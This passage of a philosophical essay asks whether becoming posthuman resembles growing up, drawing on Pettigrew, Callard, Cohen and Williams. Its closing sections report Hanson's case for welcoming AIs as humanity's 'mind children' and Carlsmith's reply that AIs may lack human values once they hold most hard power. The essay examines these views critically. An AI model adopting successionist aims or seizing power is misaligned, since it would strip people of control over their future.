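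A small calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose we start out thinking that a change is as likely to have been good as bad, and that 95% of people approve after a good change. If 90% also approve after a bad one, then learning that somebody approves hardly alters the odds. If only 20% approve after a bad change, it alters them a great deal. The probability that the change was good becomes, respectively,

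$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 0.83.$$

A contented posthuman is therefore good evidence only if she would probably have complained about a bad change.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

Growth can also make people regret the choice that led to it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the finished book would disappoint her, and she would regret writing it. Yet higher standards are something people hope to gain from an education.

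Pettigrew thinks that when you are glad or sorry about a choice, you are making the wrong comparison, because you judge both what you chose and what you turned down by the values you have afterwards. He would compare how much you would value what you got under each choice, given the values that choice would lead you to have. Suppose one pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. Either way you will prefer ice cream to sorbet, so you will be sorry if you chose the first pill and glad if you chose the second. Yet the first is clearly the better choice, because you will love what you get instead of hating it.

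His own rule treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group. She relies on her own beliefs about the facts, but uses a weighted average of what all the selves value. If we consider only a present self with weight $w$ and one later self, the value of an option is

$$V = w \times (\text{value to present self}) + (1 - w) \times (\text{value to later self}).$$

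Suppose a woman is deciding whether to become posthuman. Her present self gives staying human 10 and changing 2, while her later self gives them 0 and 12. Suppose too that she will acquire the later values whatever she does, because all her friends admire posthumans and their opinions will rub off on her. Then staying scores $10w$, and changing scores

$$2w + 12(1 - w) = 12 - 10w.$$

Changing scores higher only if $w$ is below 0.6. But she will probably acquire the new values only if she changes. In that case, if she stays human, her later self will still give staying 10, so staying scores 10 whatever the weights are, and changing scores higher only if $w$ is below 0.2.

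The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on them. He thinks we might reasonably give more weight to selves who share our memories or values, or who made sacrifices for us. He doesn't think we must treat all our selves equally, since that could alienate us from our own decisions. Equal treatment would also depend on how we count selves. The woman's present self gets half the weight if we divide her life into a human self and a posthuman self, but only 0.5 per cent if we count a new self every year for 200 years. The rule also needs a common scale for the values of different selves. Doubling the later self's numbers in the first version of the example would raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75.

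Suppose we set the weights by psychological links. On the invented figures used earlier, a girl of four keeps about 5% of her links until she is forty, so she might give her adult self about 5% of the weight. If staying a child and growing up were scored as the woman scored staying human and changing, growing up would get only 2.5, against 10 for staying a child. Few people would conclude that growing up is bad for her. Pettigrew's rule, like Williams's demand that a future life fit one's present aims, concerns what a person has reason to choose, not what is good for her, so we can't use it to identify growth. A woman indoctrinated by a cult might also give her new life 12. Her earlier self could give that opinion little weight, but she would need some other reason to distrust it.

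Pettigrew also thinks we may give weight to values we no longer hold. Roshni's grandmother gave up time she could have spent painting and walking in the country to teach her, and hoped that she would go to university. Now that her grandmother has died, Roshni may reasonably let that hope tip her decision about whether to go. Pettigrew thinks we can treat our past selves in the same way if we now benefit from sacrifices they made. A posthuman might keep up an old friendship partly because her past self saved for decades to pay for her enhancement. That would partly answer Agar's fear that people can't rely on their later selves to protect what they care about, although she would be free to let the friendship go.

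### Reaching for something half understood

Pettigrew's rule requires some idea of how much our later selves will value things, but people who set out to improve themselves often have only a vague one. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a class because she wants to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is so good about it, or she wouldn't need the class. So she acts for a value that she knows she only partly grasps. For now she might have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. If the class goes well, she will eventually listen for the music alone. Callard calls the student's reason for taking the class "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a better reason she hopes to have later.

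Approval means more when it follows this kind of effort. The student had some idea of what she was looking for, so she can tell us whether she found it, and she could have been disappointed. In a similar example from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about having fun. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, so he wonders whether to spend more time with her.

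Children sometimes aspire in this way. An eight-year-old girl who begs to help with the cooking understands some of what adults enjoy about it and wants to understand more. But a baby has no such aims, and a ten-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting doesn't aspire to puberty. Much of growing up happens to children without their aspiring to it, or their parents aspire to it on their behalf.

An adult who wants to become posthuman may be better placed than a child, at least at first. In Bostrom's story about the process, you first find it easier to concentrate and begin to hear layers of structure in music that you had missed before. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. Most people could want these things in advance. By the age of 170, you listen to music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak, and a music lover may have a faint idea of what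 that would be like. It is much harder to aspire to an emotion that no human has ever felt. Someone could still approach it in stages, each helping her understand the next, as the student does with music.

### Some marks of growth

The later self's approval isn't enough to show that a change was growth, but other features of the change might be. The person might have approved of it beforehand, or approved of each step as she came to it. The change might have come about through reasons rather than manipulation. Or she might still be able to understand what she used to value. Here is roughly how four familiar kinds of change compare.

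| Change | Approved in advance | Each step approved | Came through reasons | Old values still understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Sometimes | Often | Mostly | Usually |
| Religious conversion | Rarely | Often | Disputed | Usually |
| Addiction | No | Sometimes | No | Usually |
| Indoctrination | Rarely | Often | No | Often not |

Requiring the earlier self's approval would keep addiction from counting as growth, since hardly anybody hopes to become an addict. But it would also exclude much of education, because people can be too ignorant to want what they would later be right to value. A boy who sees no point in algebra may become an engineer and rightly be grateful that he learned it.

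Approval for each step is easier to get. One of Bostrom's conditions for preserving identity is that the person freely and competently chooses every stage. Yet a drinker may choose every drink, and a cult recruit may look forward to each meeting more than the last. The word "competently" is meant to exclude such cases, but to apply it we need to know whether the person is still responding to reasons.

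Reasons are the best way to tell education from indoctrination. A history teacher who thinks that a war was avoidable can give her pupils documents that they might use to argue the opposite, while an indoctrinator hides the documents and punishes anyone who asks. Conversion is harder to classify. Pettigrew describes Brenda, an atheist who visits the Vatican for the art and is deeply moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She goes back every day to see it, and she finds God. On the way home she is badly hurt in a car accident, and she asks for a priest before she dies. Bill, another atheist, has always been proud of facing death without religion, but he also wants a priest when he is dying and terrified. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have really changed, while Bill is only tempted to act against values he still holds. No argument converted Brenda, but nobody manipulated her either, and she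 had several days in which the feeling might have worn off.

If a change in values had to come from reasons to count as growth, hardly anyone would have grown up. Toddlers learn to share because their parents praise them when they do and scold them when they don't, and puberty brings new desires without reasons for them. A more promising test is whether the change leaves a person able to question her values. A woman whose parents took her to church every week can think about why she believes what she does, and stop going. This fits Schapiro's view that parents may rule a child only if they help her learn to govern herself. Indoctrination is meant to prevent such questioning, so later approval from indoctrinated people is weak evidence of growth. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have written a great deal about what changing values mean for rational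 choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

Understanding one's old values can't be enough to show that a change was growth, because many addicts understand why they used to care about their health. But losing that understanding is a warning sign. Agar's enhanced judge no longer sees much in Jane Austen. If she can explain why people love *Persuasion* and still thinks it has less to offer than the books she reads now, her opinion deserves some respect. If she can't explain it, she is no better a judge of Austen than the bored father is of hide-and-seek. Most adults have little understanding of what it was like to be two, though a posthuman with an excellent memory might understand her human years better.

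These last two abilities seem to me the most useful signs, because people's approval of how they have changed is more trustworthy when they could have criticised the change and still understand what they gave up. Adults can usually criticise their upbringing, but they are much worse at remembering what it was like to be small. Their confidence that they gained by growing up should therefore rest partly on other evidence, such as the fact that children are dominated and often sob uncontrollably.

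### A series of approved steps

Someone can approve of every change she makes and still end up where she would once have been appalled to find herself. Imagine a nurse whose patients' suffering keeps her awake at night. She takes a treatment that makes her care 10% less, and it helps. She sleeps better and makes fewer mistakes. A few months later, the concern she has left seems excessive to her, so she takes the treatment again. After twenty treatments, her concern has fallen to

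$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

of what it was. She now steps over a man who has collapsed in the street because she is late for lunch. At no point did she agree to more than a small change, and each time the woman who agreed was the one who had to live with it. The nurse who took the first treatment would have been horrified.

Giving the first self a veto would also prevent some of the best changes people make. Take a white farmer in Alabama in 1930 who believes in segregation. He works beside a Black man for a season and comes to respect him. The next year he eats at the man's table, and after that he argues with his brother over Black people's right to vote. Thirty years later, his daughter marries the man's son and he dances at the wedding. His younger self would have been as horrified as the nurse.

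The farmer and the nurse differ in what they could say to their earlier selves. The farmer could tell his younger self that what he believed about Black people was false, and describe the neighbour who showed him so. The young man might not listen, but he would have been given a reason. The nurse could say only that other people's pain had stopped bothering her, and her earlier self probably wouldn't think she had learned anything. So when a person changes through a long series of steps, it may help to compare each step with the beginning as well as with the step before. Every few years, she could ask whether she could justify the whole change to the person she was at the start.

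Bostrom's story about the saxophone would be a good test case. As the treatments change you, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and find new ones to talk to about things that now seem more important. Bostrom says that your life has improved "by any reasonable criteria". That may be true, but your old friends might doubt it, and so might you, before the first treatment. In the story, you and some of your new friends also start a local group to draw attention to political prisoners. You could point to that to convince your earlier self, but it would be harder to justify never ringing your old friends.

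### What we would want if we had grown up farther

The farmer's younger self may have been too stubborn to learn anything in an afternoon, so we could ask what he would have accepted with more time and better information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, used a similar idea in 2004 when he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

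The word "together" matters because Yudkowsky imagined people growing up among others, not each learning more alone. People change their minds by living with others, as the farmer did, and a person's improved wishes might depend on friendships she hasn't yet made. Yudkowsky also used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an improved wish to the person as she is now. She would agree to a wish at a short distance as soon as somebody explained it, but she might need years of teaching before one at a long distance made any sense to her.

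This attractive picture of growth assumes that we can recognise growing up. People could also spend centuries together becoming more cruel, or more callous, like the nurse. Yudkowsky guards against this partly by appealing to the people we wish we were, and to how we would want our wishes developed. That would help the nurse, who never wished to be callous, more than the farmer, who in 1930 might have wished only to be firmer in his convictions.

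Even if we could exclude bad changes, different ways of growing up might lead to different values. Suppose that twin sisters of eighteen care equally about kindness and honesty. One spends ten years nursing the dying and then ten years studying philosophy, and the other does the same things in the opposite order. At thirty-eight they have read the same books and nursed similar patients. The first now believes that a nurse should sometimes lie to spare a patient pain, and the second believes that a nurse never should. Each understands the other and can defend every step that led to her own view. More discussion might not lead them to agree.

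Now suppose there is only one sister, who might lead either of these lives. The question of what she would want if she had grown up farther then has two answers. Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement suggests counting only the values she would reach by nearly every path. She would probably oppose cruelty on all of them, while the question of the nurse's lie would stay open. But if we include enough strange paths, such as one on which she joins a cult at nineteen, there may be no values that she reaches on nearly all of them. We would have to leave the strange paths out, which we could do only if we already knew which paths counted as growing up.

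## What may be worth keeping even if the change is an improvement

Even if we were sure that a change was growth and that its result was better, there might still be a reason against it. People keep old houses and old friends when they could find better ones, and hardly anyone thinks them irrational. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends this attitude as a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen was a socialist who taught political philosophy at All Souls College, Oxford, and he remained firmly opposed to the Conservative Party. According to the *Editor's Preface* to one of his posthumous books, he set out the case for conservatism after somebody proposed that the college accept outside money.

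### The statue and its beauty

A museum director might destroy a fine statue because she needs the stone for a slightly better one. Cohen says such a person treats the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). She cares how much beauty the museum contains, but not about the statue. Somebody who values the statue itself has a reason to regret its loss even if the new one is better. Cohen also thinks a thing can be worth keeping because of its relation to a particular person. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2013) gives the example of a wedding dress, which a woman may keep although she could buy a more beautiful one.

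These reasons have limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses the view as a rule. We should replace an existing thing worth $x$ with a new one worth $y$ only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x),$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the extra weight that the existing thing gets. Suppose that the existing thing is worth 10 and the replacement 12. Whether we should make the exchange depends on the weight.

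| Conservative weight | The replacement must be worth more than | Is 12 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 11 | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | No |
| 5 | 15 | No |
| 10 | 20 | No |

Cohen admits that conservatism is "an expensive taste", since anyone with a weight of 5 will pass up real gains to keep what she has. Bostrom and Ord suspected that opponents of enhancement might think the present state is better only because they are used to it. Cohen's conservative needn't be making that mistake, because she agrees that the replacement is better.

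Bader finds an odd consequence. Suppose the weight is always 30% of a thing's value. Then only something worth more than 13 should replace the thing worth 10, so we should refuse a 12 and accept a 14. But if somebody wrongly accepts the 12, it now exists and has a weight of its own. Only something worth more than 15.6 should replace it, so the 14 is no longer good enough. Under this rule, we should also regret the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. By the same reasoning, humans could have a conservative reason not to become posthuman, and posthumans could have an equally good one not to change back.

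History may explain much of the appeal of Cohen's view. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo could make an even better statue, an Eve, by destroying his *David*. They think we should keep the *David*. But if he had only just finished the Eve and wanted to destroy it to make something better still, there would be much less reason to stop him, because nobody has had time to form a bond with it. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value, which would make the *David* worth more than it seems. Sass adds that we may still have a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to promote other kinds of value.

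### Why not keep a child a child?

A four-year-old is valuable as she is, and nobody will ever be quite like her again. If we have a reason to keep valuable things even when something better could replace them, her parents seem to have a reason to give her Erin's pills. Hardly any parents would do so, and a conservative has to explain why they are right to refuse.

Perhaps childhood is valuable partly because it passes. Cohen says that bonfires and shooting stars disappear by nature, and Nebel adds sandcastles and chalk drawings on the pavement. We may be sorry when the tide comes in, but we have no reason to make the sandcastle last forever. Nebel worries, though, that if we let the sandcastle go because keeping it would make it less valuable, we seem to care about the amount of value after all. Parents can avoid this difficulty because they can care about the girl as well as her childhood.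 If getting better at things is one of the goods of childhood, as Tomlin suggests, a childhood that never ended would be worse for her.

Human adulthood also ends, but at present it ends in old age and death, and its value doesn't come from leading to them. On Schapiro's account, an adult has already finished the task that childhood sets. So an adult who stays human doesn't spoil her adulthood in the way that Erin spoils her childhood, and this explanation doesn't make it similarly permissible for her to become posthuman. An exception might be someone who has always seen her life as a way of becoming wiser, and for whom stopping would defeat that purpose.

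A conservative could say instead that parents have a reason to keep their daughter small, but the benefits of growing up outweigh it. Cohen allows that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, though we should still lament what we have lost. This fits how many parents feel. A father may be sad to give away his daughter's first shoes without wishing she still wore them. This view would also permit people to become posthuman if they gained enough.

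But whether a girl should grow up doesn't seem to depend on how much she gains. Gheaus thinks that childhood and adulthood may be about equally valuable. If each is worth 10, she gains nothing by growing up, and even the smallest conservative weight would favour the pills. One could agree with Gheaus about the values and still be horrified by parents who used the pills for this reason. Children have other reasons to grow up, such as that their parents will die, but the horror doesn't seem to depend on those either. And on the Caterpillar View, which denies that we can measure children and adults by one standard, we couldn't weigh childhood against adulthood at all.

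A better explanation is that parents should keep the person, not the stage of life. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". The college has added buildings, plumbing and electricity without becoming a different college, and a girl who grows up is still the same girl. Pugh and colleagues distinguish improving something from replacing it. A man who leaves his wife for someone more charming treats her as replaceable, but a woman can hope that her husband will become less envious without treating him that way. They mention Michael Sandel's observation that parents love children as they are and also try to help them become better.

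This distinction also keeps Bader's rule from giving absurd results. Suppose that the conservative weight is 20% and that a woman could improve her memory by 10% a year. If every improvement counted as a replacement, she should refuse each one, even though her memory would be 2.6 times as good after ten years. Yet she should accept the same total improvement in a single step. But the rule doesn't apply if she is improving something she already has.

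Nebel's own theory explains why the person matters more than the stage. He thinks that when we should care about a thing's good for its own sake, this concern gives us reason to preserve it. A four-year-old girl has a good of her own, but it is hard to see how her being four could have one. Concern for her good will normally lead her parents to help her grow up. It would also stop them from reducing her to the condition of Nagel's contented infant, even if she would survive the change.

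If this is right, conservatism permits an adult to become posthuman as long as she survives and the change is good for her, but it doesn't permit replacing her with a better person. Schneider fears that some enhancements would do the latter. The heirs would replace everybody, since none of them belonged to the old population.

### How much a college can change

Cohen thought his view counted against enhancement. He describes a man replacing the defective parts of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and calls the scene "ghastly". He also says he wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad features, even if genetic engineering could remove ones like envy, partly because they are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish.

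Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view improves on the usual appeals to human nature. Critics of enhancement often have trouble explaining why evolution, which has no aims, should have produced something especially worth protecting. Cohen doesn't have to claim that it did, because on his view, if we had evolved differently, we would have had reason to keep that nature instead.

Even so, they find no general objection to enhancement here. Cohen held that justice always overrides conservatism, and that nobody should be worse off through bad luck. Having little natural talent is bad luck, so his own principles seem to support enhancing the people who have least. Other enhancements preserve what we already value. In one of their examples, Edward's father dies at 72, regretting the many things he never did. Edward takes drugs that give him thirty more years and stop him from ageing, which the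 authors compare to repairing the stonework of an old building. In another, Charles is so envious that his marriage is in trouble. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy, because he cares far more about his marriage. (Cohen was worried about removing envy from everyone, which Charles doesn't propose.)

For larger changes, Pugh and colleagues ask whether the change is "organic", meaning that it respects existing value and doesn't break our sense of a shared history. All Souls could exchange quills for typewriters and typewriters for computers, but it couldn't turn its chapel into a gym. Speed matters less than one might expect. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be wrong even if it went up very slowly, while electricians could wire the college in a week and do no harm. They conclude that Cohen's view gives us reason to be wary of sudden and radical enhancement,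 but that it limits how we should enhance people rather than forbidding enhancement. It may even favour extending existing people's lives over creating new generations.

They admit that "organic" is hard to define. They suggest that it has to do with continuity of form and function, but a baby who becomes a tax lawyer changes at least as much in both as a chapel that becomes a gym. If growing up is still organic, it must be because a shared history connects the two stages. The lawyer's mother, for example, taught her to read and still has photographs of her as a child. A posthuman could have a similar history, and it could be better recorded, so requiring a shared history doesn't rule out even a very deep change in an adult if that history stays intact. The requirement counts more heavily against a sudden break, such as the one the authors discuss from Robert Sparrow, who suggested that we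 could arrange for all newborns to be female.

### Austen and folk songs

A person can survive a change and still lose things that were worth keeping. In his letter to Danaher, Agar says that much of what we most value doing and experiencing depends on our having roughly human abilities. We value Jane Austen's novels for what we learn from them about human beings, and we relate to our spouses and children in distinctively human ways. In *Persuasion*, Anne Elliot is twenty-seven and regrets having broken off her engagement eight years earlier. Readers feel for her because eight years is a large part of anyone's youth. Somebody who expected to be young for a thousand years might follow the plot without understanding why those eight years matter so much.

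Bostrom answers with the examples of a Schoenberg lover who still delights in folk songs and an admirer of Cézanne who still enjoys watching a sunrise. He is right that a taste for complicated things needn't spoil simple ones. But Schoenberg's admirers fall in love and grow old, so they still have a good deal in common with the people in the songs, and the example is weaker evidence about listeners whose lives are quite different. On the other hand, modern women who can earn their own living and get divorced still love Austen, whose heroines could hardly do either. A posthuman with an excellent memory and ordinary feelings would probably love her too. Someone whose emotions had changed would be more likely to lose that love, unless she could still feel the old emotions at times. One of Bostrom's conditions for preserving identity is that new capacities shouldn't prevent people from periodically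 exercising their old ones.

Bostrom adds that if posthumans lost the ability to enjoy some simple things, they could compensate by creating new cultural riches. Cohen would disagree. Bostrom treats *Persuasion* as if it were worth 10 and a posthuman novel worth 12 could make up for losing it. People who love *Persuasion* may admit that the new book is better and still regret that nobody can enjoy the old one. They would surely feel the same about a husband who was replaced by a better one. The regret doesn't settle whether they should become posthuman, but it shows they would be giving something up.

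It also helps to explain why adults have more to lose than children do. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that our reasons for keeping things rest on attachment. Breaking an attachment is painful, and somebody who always looks for improvements may be less happy than somebody content with what she has. A four-year-old girl may be very attached to a bedtime song, but she hasn't loved it for fifty years, and her interest will probably fade gently. If an adult's love of Austen faded the same way, she might feel no pain. Quigley's reason for keeping it would then be weaker, even though the adult would still have lost the attachment that Agar wants to protect.

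### Whose side are posthumans on?

Some people would object to a posthuman future even if everyone in it read Austen, because they are on the side of human beings. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, defends this kind of partiality against philosophers such as Peter Singer, who call it speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks that human beings are more important to us, though not to the universe, which has no point of view from which anything matters. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

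Williams also thinks the comparison with racism fails. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom thought it enough to mention someone's race, so they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of Black people. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Williams acknowledges that critics may take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends him against several critics, including Julian Savulescu, who objects that Williams ignores how arbitrary it is to give weight to species membership.

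Williams imagines that kind and reasonable aliens arrive on Earth. They are much better than we are at running peaceful societies, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble. So they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to a coherent ethical idea, loyalty to one's species, which we already use without having to spell it out. He thinks "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask if the aliens went on to conclude that things would never improve here until we were gone.

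Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, applies this argument to the debate about genetic enhancement, where transhumanists tend to hold that species membership is morally irrelevant. But posthumans needn't be like the aliens. They might be our children, or ourselves at 230, and parents stay loyal to a daughter who turns out to be cleverer than they are. If our loyalty is to people who share our lives and descend from us, it could extend to posthumans. If it is to members of our biological species, it still includes the healthy woman of 170, though perhaps not somebody with thoroughly altered genes. Williams gives us a reason to be partial to "us", but he doesn't settle who that includes.

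He also warns that hopes for self-improvement can be close to self-hatred, especially when people want to justify every aspect of human life to some higher authority. That may be true of some transhumanists. Pugh and colleagues answer that we can want to improve what we love. Children are a good example, since a boy who can't wait to grow up doesn't usually despise children.

### Keeping humanity going

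Loyalty to human beings might also be loyalty to humanity as a whole. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy lives make the world better. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response is to want to sustain it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups this second reason with Cohen's conservatism, since both treat humanity as something valuable that already exists and that we should conserve. If only the number of happy lives mattered, happy posthumans would do just as well as happy humans, but the second reason makes it matter whether posthumans would still be humanity.

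*'Humanity'*, an article on what the word refers to, notes that Frick asks what humanity's survival consists in but gives no positive answer. It also suggests that few people, when pressed, think humanity is just all living humans. They seem to have in mind something more like a corporate body, which is independent of its members. All Souls College, for example, still exists, though everyone who belonged to it in 1800 is dead. Humanity could likewise survive the replacement of every person in it, which happens about once a century.

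But we would still have to decide which changes are like plumbing and which are like turning the chapel into a gym, and that depends on what we value about humanity. If we value it because people make music, study the stars and look after one another, posthumans might continue it and do these things better. If we also value the shape of a human life, which begins in helplessness and has only a few decades of full strength, then something we value would be lost if people stayed young for a thousand years, even if they still looked human. Pugh and colleagues raise a further doubt, which is that Cohen defends keeping things that already exist, and what exists now is particular people. Unless humanity is itself such a thing, his argument applies to the changes we make to ourselves but not to the kind of children we have.

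Conservatism allows us to add to what we have. In one version of the story about Michelangelo, he has enough stone to make the Eve without destroying the *David*. Similarly, some people could become posthuman while others went on living human lives, and nobody would have to give up Austen or growing old together. These things would be lost if the posthumans crowded the others out, or if eventually nobody chose to stay human. Languages sometimes die out this way over a few generations, without being banned, because parents reasonably want their children to speak a more useful one.

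The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending the species, which could leave those generations with a painful conflict. If he is right about the partial reasons, much would depend on what the last humans were attached to. Someone who had spent her life compiling a dictionary might be content to leave it to posthumans who wanted to finish it, but posthumans could do much less for her if she had hoped for human grandchildren.

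## Does the analogy hold for humanity and its successors?

So far, the comparison with childhood has mostly concerned one person who changes and lives on. People who apply it to humanity as a whole often confuse it with a second comparison, to a parent whose children outlive her, which supports different conclusions. Someone who leaves her dictionary for posthumans to finish is in the parent's position, since she may be proud of them but won't live to see them finish it.

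### Growing up and leaving children

A girl who becomes a woman lives through both stages, but her father dies and she goes on living in his house. Humanity might grow into its successors, as the girl grows into a woman, or it might die and be survived by them, as the father is by his daughter.

It is easy to confuse having a better life yourself with your descendants having one. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* predicts that technology will make our descendants' lives immeasurably better than ours, then quotes Bostrom's story in which you have just celebrated your own 170th birthday. If only your descendants have these lives, you don't experience them yourself.

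Growing up isn't a misfortune for the girl, partly because she is the one who gets to be an adult. If her father is dying at fifty, he may be very glad that she is healthy, but her years don't replace the ones he is losing. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because they would die anyway, they love their children, and burying them would be worse. These reasons apply only partly to humanity. Parents die whether or not they have children, but humanity has no fixed lifespan, so its successors might be what ends it.

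People who welcome a posthuman future are divided in the same way. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many of them reject replacement by AI and want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, for instance by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks both groups want something that would end our biological species, and objects to the label "AI successionism" because it hides this. That is a fair complaint about the species, but only the people who hope to survive as posthumans are relying on the comparison with growing up.

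Perhaps humanity is like a college, which outlives all its members. Then a population that changes over ten generations might be one humanity growing from childhood to adulthood. But it is the members who enjoy a college's new library. A girl who grows up gets the benefits of adulthood herself, while the benefits of humanity's adulthood would go to people who weren't alive for its childhood.

### Seven conditions for a population

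Bostrom had a single person in mind when he wrote his seven conditions for preserving identity. Here is how they apply to the two cases in which nobody survives from beginning to end.

| Condition | Ten generations | The heirs |
|---|---|---|
| New capacities come without the loss of old ones | Makes sense | Makes sense, though nobody gains a capacity |
| The change is gradual | Makes sense | The handover can be gradual, but nobody changes |
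| The subject freely and competently chooses each step | Parents choose for their children | The old population may choose, but not for itself |
| Old capacities can still be exercised at times | Makes sense | Only the heirs could exercise them |
| Old memories and many basic desires remain | Only through teaching and records | Only if the heirs care to learn |
| Many old relationships remain | Only between neighbouring generations | Only while both populations are alive |
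| The change fits the subject's life story | It can fit a shared history | It depends on who tells the history |

The conditions about capacities and gradual change apply to a population quite easily. The ones about memory and life story apply if we let history stand in for memory. The condition about relationships mostly fails, since a woman in the first generation may know her granddaughter but will never meet anyone in the tenth.

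The analogy is even harder to sustain for choice. Suppose there are ten steps, and 80% of each generation approves of the next one, independently of what their parents thought. Then only about 11% of family lines would have approved of every step, because $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. Even in those lines, no individual would have approved of more than one or two. A population can vote on each step, but that differs from one person repeatedly making decisions about her own life.

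A population that met all seven conditions as well as it could would have kept its culture going, which is worth a good deal. But Bostrom's conditions were supposed to reassure someone that she would be there to enjoy the result, and they can't do that when applied to a population.

### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec used both comparisons in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He described a robot surgeon who moves a patient's mind into a machine bit by bit while the patient stays awake, so the same person lives through the change. But the title refers to intelligent machines that inherit our culture and set off on their own, while we fade away like aged parents.

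The economist Robin Hanson took up the second idea in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which Quillette published in 2023. His argument has four premises:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of her shape her own behaviour and that of her descendants. For at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture, not DNA.
2. We are giving AIs tendencies to express and value such things as laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy, because we want them to share our world.
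3. AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on.
4. Natural selection favours instincts that lead us to favour our descendants, including very strange ones.

The first three premises imply that AIs will be our descendants, and the fourth implies that our fear of them is what Hanson calls "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares this mistake to keeping everyone on Earth because people who settle in space might one day outnumber those who stay.

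On this definition, Jane Austen, who had no children, has thousands of descendants among novelists who learned irony from her. That is a reasonable meaning of "heir". But parents don't love their children because the children meet a definition, and we would still have to find out whether AIs were heirs anyone could be glad to have. The fourth premise is weaker. Natural selection also favours having as many children as one can raise, but a woman who stops at two hasn't made a mistake. The settlers in space are human, so comparing AIs to them works only if AIs will resemble us about as closely as the settlers would.

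### If values will drift anyway

Another of Hanson's arguments doesn't depend on calling AIs our descendants. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, as people have often done to groups they wanted to exclude or dominate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill us or take our property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both. He thinks AIs will be more like us than we expect, since they will fill roles designed for humans and live under laws, and that future humans will be less like us than we expect. Human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition, chance and new technology rather than careful thought, and they may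 be very different again in another ten generations. If so, people who fear only the AIs are simply favoring humans.

Carlsmith finds the claim about AIs under-argued. Training an AI to be useful in a human economy needn't give it human values, and laws that protect us now might stop doing so once AIs hold most of the hard power. He takes the claim about humans more seriously. If Hanson is right, and our descendants will come to care only about something as pointless to us as making paperclips, then anyone who wants the future to contain something of value has a reason to guide how values change. But that wouldn't be a reason to worry less about AI.

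Hanson says we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Harman's fourteen-year-old would be glad of her baby for a similar reason. Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection, that they left us alone. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if we could persuade him that slavery is wrong. But Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values. If the Greeks would be horrified by us however long they thought about it, their restraint is a poor model for how we should treat our successors.

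Carlsmith argues that guiding what future people value need not be brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who cares about duty, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never exists. He still feels uneasy about controlling what later people value, and thinks any guidance should leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection.

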